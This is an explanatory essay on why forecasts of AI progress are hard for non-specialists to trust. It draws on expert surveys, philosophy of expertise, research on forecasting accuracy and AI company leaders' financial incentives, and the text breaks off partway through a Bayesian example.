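# Why non-specialists struggle to find trustworthy forecasts of AI progress

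## What a non-specialist needs from an AI forecast, and who offers one

A forecast of AI progress is a checkable prediction of what artificial intelligence will be able to do by a given date, ideally with a probability. Most people who want one cannot make it themselves, so a civil servant drafting a budget or a student choosing a degree has to rely on someone who works closer to the technology.

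The forecasts that attract the most attention are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, looked for experts who could say when to expect it. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd concluded that there are none, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses." Although every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, Todd found that expert opinion could neither rule in nor rule out AGI before 2030.

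A non-specialist here means someone with no technical training and no access to AI companies' private information. They need a forecast that gives a date and a probability for an event an outsider could recognise. Careful question-writing can provide all of this, but it does little to give them the other thing they need, which is a reason to believe one forecaster over another.

### The people who make forecasts

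The leaders of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), see the next generation of systems before the rest of the world does. Their technical staff know particular experiments in more detail, though often only their own team's. Both groups are insiders, meaning that they have access to unpublished models, data or plans.

Academic researchers understand how the methods work, but many have no inside access to AI companies and must rely on public information to predict what a company will release next year. Superforecasters earned the title by being highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and are skilled at turning patchy evidence into a probability. Platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of hundreds of volunteers, and the pooled figures have done well on near-term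 politics and economics. Members of the public know how AI has appeared in their own work but have little else to go on.

### Probabilities and calibration

A forecast that gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039 means the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that AGI will arrive by then, not that it will arrive in 2039. If AGI arrived in 2035, that would not by itself make the forecast wrong. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A single date in a headline is usually a median reported without its range.

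One outcome rarely refutes a probability, so forecasters have to be judged on many forecasts. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Because AGI will arrive once or not at all, nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on AGI itself. Readers can only check it on other questions and hope that it carries over.

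Researchers also score individual forecasts. The simplest common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the penalty to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and no such rule applies to forecasts made in press interviews.

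### What counts as AGI

Two people can give the same year for AGI and mean different events. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he has proposed testing for this by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *«Це вже скоро»* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, adds that he expects AGI to differ from today's models by reasoning consistently and offering original ideas.

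Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours finds it both too strict and too loose. A system that could do any office job would fail if it lacked a capable robot body, while another could pass without being able to complete a long project or come up with a new scientific idea.

One monthly survey of experts uses a more exact definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A more expensive system would not count, though it might well meet Hassabis's definition.

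### How far apart the answers are

That survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answered. The organisers sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel includes many heavily cited professors and 20 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.

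Each survey contains five or six questions. Panelists give a probability for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, they usually give three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They see background data and the exact criteria the organisers will use to settle each question, and they write out their reasons. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are also prizes for accuracy, judged by proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

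Many of the people the organisers invited never answered. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, which raised the companies' share to 16% and did not change the main results. Weighting is standard polling practice and works for differences the pollster has measured, but it cannot correct for any difference in views between employees who had time for the survey and colleagues who were too busy.

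The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These years assume that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. When the organisers asked how likely that is, the median answer was 80% from both experts and superforecasters. Accounting for the other 20% moves the dates later. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is reached somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since it combines medians taken across different people.) The dates also depend on when the panel recognises AGI. If AGI arrived and half the panel disputed it for three years, the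 later date would count.

The table lists these answers alongside Hassabis's and the figures 80,000 Hours collected from Metaculus and two groups of superforecasters. One group took part in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting exercise. The other, Samotsvety, is a team with an especially good record and a long-standing interest in AI.

| Forecaster and date | Definition of AGI | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
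|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | No probability given; "two to three years" | No probability given |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, with a cost limit | 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | As for LEAP experts | – | 2047, if before 2100 |
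| Samotsvety, 2023 | As for Metaculus | About 2029 | – |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | As for Metaculus | 2048 | – |

Hassabis's window points to 2028 or 2029, about two decades before the median LEAP expert's date. Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years. Kanchwala also cites a January 2025 projection by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would beat almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Kanchwala warns that the two men's definitions differ and that agreement on a number does not make it right.

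Different definitions surely explain some of the gap, since LEAP's cost limit and its requirement of majority agreement both push the date back. But a machine that could rediscover general relativity is hardly a lower bar than one that outperforms a good accountant, so the definitions seem unlikely to account for twenty years. The two superforecaster groups used the same definition, and their dates for a 25% chance were still almost twenty years apart. ChatGPT came out between the two exercises, and Samotsvety's members had thought much more about AI than the other group had. A date attributed only to "superforecasters" would therefore have depended mostly on which superforecasters were asked and when.

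Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in LEAP. Experts disagree within each profession. The top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to make up more than half of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs, while the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. The public mostly expects slower progress than experts do. Asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

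### The novice and the two experts

In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a general form of this problem, in which a novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with the scientist's own, but a novice has no opinions on the subject worth trusting and no time to become an expert before deciding. Goldman asks whether the novice can ever be justified in believing one expert over the other, and examines five kinds of evidence that might help.

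The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. One example is the claim that the next, larger training run will bring another jump in ability. The best evidence for it may come from a model that the speaker's employer has not released. Goldman says that if one expert meets every objection and the other never does, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more, even without following the details. But he warns that quick, polished answers are poor signs of knowledge. People who run AI companies get a lot of practice at giving such answers in interviews.

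Counting heads seems safer. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it fails. Let H be the claim in dispute. Learning that expert X believes H should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false).

If X would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the odds double. A second believer, Y, multiplies them again by

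P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y reached the view independently and is as reliable as X, the odds double again. If Y repeats X, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if a hundred people repeat X, or if Y repeats X only some of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. AI forecasters read the same benchmark results (scores on fixed sets of test tasks) and each other's predictions. LEAP lets panelists compare their forecasts with everyone else's, which may well improve the forecasts but makes later agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

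Goldman's next kind of evidence is credentials, which other experts issue. In AI, existing credentials certify at most part of the skill a forecaster needs. A doctorate in machine learning certifies skill at research, which differs from skill at judging where the field is heading. Superforecasters earn their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a short time. Nobody awards a qualification in forecasting AI over decades, because nobody has yet shown that they can do it.

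A novice can more easily find evidence of experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, the novice should lean towards the other. This works less well in AI, because the people with the largest stake in a forecast also have the best view of unreleased systems, so ignoring them discards information along with the bias. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the novice has no unbiased expert to turn to.

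That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. His example is an eclipse. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. A novice can therefore verify the expertise of someone who gets many such predictions right. Short-range AI forecasts can be checked in the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that over the preceding 18 months company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while experts expected slower progress than occurred. It is not yet known whether accuracy over 18 months carries over to decades, though the LEAP organisers hope to study this. Novices may also be unable to check for themselves whether AGI has arrived. LEAP's organisers had to define its arrival by a majority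 vote of their own panel, so a novice would still rely on experts to learn whether the forecasts had been right.

### Four obstacles

Each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence runs into trouble with AI, and four causes account for most of it.

One problem is incentive bias, which distorts what people say or come to believe when one forecast serves them better than another. It need not involve lying. For example, a chief executive who has staked a company on rapid AI progress may sincerely come to expect it.

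A selection effect can bias the forecasts people hear even when the forecasters, unlike the chief executive, have no financial stake in them. It arises when the people who are heard differ systematically from those who are not. For example, if researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, a poll of its staff will lean towards early dates even if every answer is honest.

Non-disclosure agreements forbid employees to reveal confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Companies also withhold some models and results, so an outsider who argues from published work may be arguing about last year's systems.

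No one person knows everything that a forecast of AI's effect on the world depends on. The engineers who train a model know how it performs, the finance department knows what the next one will cost, and an economist in a university may know how slowly hospitals or law firms adopt new tools. Their knowledge would still be divided even if no contract restricted what they could say and everyone spoke candidly.

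## Knowing how AI works and being able to forecast it

An expert who faced none of the four obstacles, with nothing to gain, nothing to hide and access to every laboratory, could still forecast badly. Forecasting AI takes more than the knowledge of algorithms, data and hardware needed to build it. It also takes a sense of what investors and regulators will do, and the habit of putting a number on a belief and checking it later, which a researcher can spend a whole career on algorithms without acquiring.

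AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Its paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and warns that they may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect progress.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

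The psychologist Gary Klein studied fireground commanders and was impressed by their judgement. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and acted on it. They had learned to recognise patterns over more than a decade of real and simulated fires. By contrast, when Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain, which he called the illusion of validity.

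Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be predictable, with stable links between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those links, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition can be trusted. A predictable environment can still involve a lot of luck. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but good play wins often enough for them to learn from it.

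AI researchers get quick feedback on much of their daily work. Someone who trains models often learns within days whether a change helped, and after a few years should have good hunches about what to try next.

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores also come fairly close to meeting the conditions, because scores tend to follow trends and forecasters learn the answer within months. In August 2025 Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd found that forecasts like this one fell about halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. They also ignored the shape of the curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd reports better forecasts after correcting both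 mistakes. This is one forecaster's account of their own progress, but it shows that feedback can improve forecasts. Feedback also has limits, since the trend had changed speed without warning and a benchmark at 94% leaves almost nothing more to practise on.

AGI has never been achieved, so nobody has seen which signs come before it. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that it would arrive in 2050 still can't check that forecast ten years later. The same researcher may have excellent intuitions about training models and feel just as sure of the forecast as of those intuitions.

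Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which also matters in the many AGI forecasts that rest on explicit calculations, such as extrapolating the growth of computing power. Calculation helps because other people can check it. But to get a date for AGI from a trend line, forecasters must decide how long the trend will last and what point on it counts as AGI, and those decisions are largely intuitive.

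### Tetlock's political experts

In the best-known study of experts forecasting under poor conditions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, they estimated the probabilities that things would stay as they were, move one way, or move the other. Tetlock asked experts about topics inside and outside their specialities, which let him compare specialists with well-read outsiders, or "dilettantes". He also compared their forecasts with those produced by crude rules, such as giving every outcome the same probability or assuming that recent trends would continue.

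In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that most experts forecast little better than chance and no better than people forecasting outside their specialty. Statistical models beat the experts. Experts who drew on many theories consistently beat those who relied on one.

People have since overstated this finding. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, traced a popular claim that amateurs had beaten American intelligence analysts by 30%. The claim came from an unpublished study that pooled the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than it used for the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' lead was about 10% and not statistically significant. One of the review's two authors helps to run the forecasting team Samotsvety, and so had little reason to play down what amateurs can do.

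Tetlock's result may not apply as well to technology. His experts had to predict events that a single leader's decision could overturn. Benchmark scores and computing costs change more smoothly, and statistical models do best on smooth trends with plenty of data. Technical knowledge is also harder to pick up. A bright generalist can read up on a foreign election in a weekend, but the Institute for Progress points out that most people would not even understand a question about research mathematics. Finally, Tetlock's averages do not show how the best experts compare with the best forecasters, and the review found too little data to judge.

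Having both subject knowledge and forecasting experience seems to help. In a project covering 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Tetlock's study is a good reason to doubt an AI researcher whose only forecasting credential is a job title, but not to prefer someone who knows nothing about AI.

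### One survey, several answers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the 2023 round, 2,778 of them answered.

The organisers asked for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents got "fixed years" and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within, say, 10, 20 or 40 years. The other half got "fixed probabilities" and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both kinds of answer are points on a curve of probability over time, and someone with a settled view should produce the same curve either way.

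The organisers also described human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when, for every *occupation*, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. For any year *t*, then,

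P(all occupations by *t*) ≥ P(all tasks by *t*).

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any processing:

| What the researchers had to estimate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
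| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all tasks said 20. Those asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. Asking for a probability instead of a number of years therefore doubled the forecast time. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the same doubling, from 17 years to 34. They do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they combine the answers to both.

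The difference between the columns is even larger. The median researcher gave all tasks a 50% chance within 40 years and all occupations a 10% chance within 50, which violates the inequality by a wide margin. In the combined results, the chance reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Surveying more researchers would not close the gap between 2047, their answer to the question about tasks, and 2116, their answer to the question about occupations. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The experimenter built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the clinicians' own rules consistently. Averaging many people's answers removes much of this random inconsistency,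 but it cannot remove a shift that affects everyone who reads the same wording. Thousands of responses make 2047 a precise measure of how researchers answer the question about tasks, and would do the same for 2116 and the question about occupations.

Respondents may have seen a difference between the questions that the organisers had not intended. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list some possible differences in the preprint of the same paper. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or ignored the instruction about adoption. People asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

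The assumption about science can hardly explain the seventy years unless researchers expected a catastrophe to halt science for much of the century. It seems more likely that they were focusing on a difficult job, though we can't tell from the survey. When the organisers sorted the jobs people had named, the largest category was "computer and mathematical", which includes much of the respondents' own profession.

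Most readers never learn that there were two dates. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. Descriptions of the questions can also be inaccurate. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the size of the gap correctly, but describes the earlier milestone as machines that match a typical human in most professions. That would be much easier to achieve than the survey's actual milestone, so the description makes the gap look reasonable.

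Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and quote two points on the curve: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this summary leaves out a lot of disagreement. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extended that pace forward. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks. This method ignores any acceleration, and researchers may misjudge the distance left, but it draws on progress they have seen themselves.

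### Milestones already passed

The survey also covers narrower milestones, many of which have since come due. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander scored 32 of them, warning that when AI first managed something is often a matter of opinion. The 2016 forecasts looked very good: six milestones had come later than the median forecast and six earlier. But nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast from 2022 and none later, and the researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

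AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. By Alexander's scoring, AI could write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2021. The median researcher surveyed in the summer of 2022 expected this in 2025. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so thought the question meant a harder task. But ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

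Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds right, such as "five to ten years" for a problem of medium difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. Their predicted dates would then have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas forecasts based on evidence would have stayed the same if there was no news. The median date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 panel succeeded partly by luck, because five to ten years happened to be correct for many tasks.

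Technical knowledge barely helped researchers predict the order in which AI would master tasks, though it should help with the order even if the dates are guesswork. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. When he wrote, AI had still not managed the task they expected soonest, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

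The biggest miss was in mathematics. The 2023 survey's combined forecast was that AI would be able to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 22 years, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in 27. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and 1,580 researchers responded (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to Todd, their median date for a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

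A single early solution would prove little, but this one appears to have come 28 years ahead of a forecast less than two years old, and a series of earlier forecasts had missed in the same direction. People with more forecasting practice also failed to predict it. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known solutions and its ability to have new ideas.

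### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's organisers write their questions with more care than most, but one of their first headline results was still flawed. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

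As with AGI, the organisers had left the verdict to the panel itself, so they instead asked the experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to vote for "rapid", so nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the vote shares they predicted. Similarly, a candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote has a far better than 55% chance of winning the election.

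Readers noticed the error, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A non-specialist who read only the first version could have spotted the error only by looking up the original question.

### The case for asking anyway

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who leads the organisation, concedes that the experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions are among the survey's main weaknesses and advises treating the numbers as rough estimates. She defends the survey by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing, since a government that rushes a technology or regulates it heavily is already acting on a guess about how it will turn out. Where no trustworthy model exists, she argues, the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide.

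This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the survey and plan as if AI will stay as it is, because that plan also relies on a forecast, one that nobody has had to defend. It is less helpful to an official choosing between 2047 and 2116. Grace also does not directly test whether the researchers' guesses are more accurate than those of the officials they might advise.

Changes between survey rounds are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical, so any effect of the wording should be about equal in each round. Researchers disagreed by decades about when human-level AI would arrive, but under both wordings they came to expect it sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier when the question was about all tasks and 48 years earlier when it was about all occupations.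 The 2023 round drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among the newcomers.

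## What company leaders gain from the forecasts they give

A chief executive who is about to sell shares may gain billions from forecasting an early date, while the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey had little to gain from saying 2047 instead of 2116. This incentive can bias a leader's forecast in three ways.

A leader can lie by giving a date they don't believe. They can also practise selective emphasis, saying only what they believe but mentioning the benchmark score that doubled and leaving out the one that stalled. Or they can fall into motivated belief, sincerely believing something because it benefits them. Someone who has told investors and recruits for years that AGI is near may check the evidence against it more harshly than the evidence for it.

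### Who pays for "soon"

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Mark Zuckerberg said superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at everything) was "in sight" while his company, Meta, was spending billions on it. Elon Musk gave a 100% chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030.

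Such forecasts most obviously help company leaders raise money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors therefore got about 6.7% of the company. If they had valued it at half as much, the existing owners would have given up about 13.5% for the same money. A valuation that high depends mostly on future profits, and therefore on a forecast of what the company's models will be able to do.

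The share price mattered even more in November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the listing, on the 19th, as the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, with proceeds of $81 billion. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that 956 million of the 980 million shares were new ones sold by Anthropic. Each extra dollar on the price therefore brought the company about $956 million before fees. The final price of $83 was five dollars above the top of the range it had announced eight days earlier.

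Anthropic's legal structure weakens this pressure a little. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they can keep control without pleasing the market. But the company still has to pay for computing power, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would be hard to justify if progress were about to slow.

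Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already forecast something similar in a January 2026 essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He wrote that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor autonomously. Amodei may well be right, but his forecast also gives investors a reason to buy the shares.

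Recruitment and sales probably also give leaders a reason to forecast rapid progress, though these effects are harder to document. An engineer comparing job offers will value an AI company's shares more if AGI seems near, and a customer who expects AI to transform their industry within two years has a reason to sign a contract now.

Leaders can also use forecasts to influence regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described AI as advancing "at a lightning pace" and compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but very slow tree. A legislator who accepts that description will want advice quickly, and AI companies are well placed to give it. The following month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry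 Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics soon alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics can easily make that charge against any company that asks for regulation, but it is hard to test before the rules are written.

### What securities law changes

Anyone who sells shares by lying about them risks a fraud case, whether or not the company is listed. Lies are harder to prove in forecasts, because an honest forecast can turn out wrong. American law therefore gives special treatment to "forward-looking statements", which include projections of revenue and management's plans for its products. A prediction about a company's own next model fits this category more clearly than a prediction about when AGI will arrive.

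In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" for these statements. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors who sue over a forecast lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the executive behind it actually knew it was false. The safe harbor imposes no duty to update a forecast, so a leader who quietly changes their mind can leave the old date uncorrected.

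The safe harbor covers only companies that already report to the regulator, so it did not cover Anthropic while the company was private. Anthropic could instead rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which protects forecasts that come with sufficient warnings and no intent to deceive. Private companies can use this doctrine too, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024).

The IPO then brought stricter rules. The statute's safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also restricts what a company may say to promote its shares during a "quiet period", which lasts at least from the filing of its registration statement until the SEC declares it effective. The law professor Amanda Rose argues that the IPO exclusion prevents nearly all public projections by management. If so, the public hears least about what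 a company's leaders expect while people are deciding whether to buy its shares. The quiet period did not apply to Demis Hassabis when he gave the Wall Street Journal his AGI forecast in October, because his employer listed long ago.

Companies can still attract attention during this period. The Information reported that the website for SpaceX's 2026 offering linked to a video interview with the company's finance chief. The rules may also loosen. Bloomberg's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome reform.

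Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the legal safe harbor for forecasts covers what its leaders say. Because it doesn't protect forecasts they actually know to be false, they have some reason not to lie, but little to fear if they sincerely believe a forecast, even if the share price influenced that belief. Investors can also sue over omissions that make a statement misleading. This limits selective emphasis, but the warnings that protect leaders when a forecast is mistaken also protect them when it is one-sided.

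The law gives companies a reason to sound gloomy in a prospectus, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about. Lawyers therefore list every hazard they can think of. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) quotes Atkins calling such sections "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings are weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

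Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about risks to anyone but investors. Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to mention every danger, and its bankers had a reason to describe them all mildly, so a reader can infer little from the length of the list or its calm tone.

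### Reasons to say "not yet"

Leaders also have reasons to make AI sound slower or safer than they think it is. One is that governments regulate technology that alarms them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identifies that problem as the government's power to shut the company down. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Customers may also become alarmed. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and according to Nolan, the company warns in the filing that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or look elsewhere.

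Some technology leaders would lose business if people came to expect AGI soon. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, has called the excitement about AGI a form of "hypnosis", Gizmodo reports. Customers who expect AI to write their software within a few years have less reason to sign long contracts with Salesforce, so his scepticism warrants as much caution as Altman's optimism.

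The direction of bias in company leaders' forecasts depends on the subject and the audience. The same executive may want investors to expect fast progress and regulators to expect manageable risk. On timing, I expect the incentive to predict fast progress to be stronger than the incentive to predict slow progress at a frontier company, because the company needs tens of billions of dollars now and may never face the regulation its leaders fear. On danger, the incentives are too mixed to say which way the forecasts lean.

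### How much a biased forecast is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive soon, and then hears a company leader predict it. The leader would say "soon" 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new probability is

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85) = 0.19 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 22%.

The forecast has moved the listener by two percentage points. If the leader says "not soon" instead, the probability falls to

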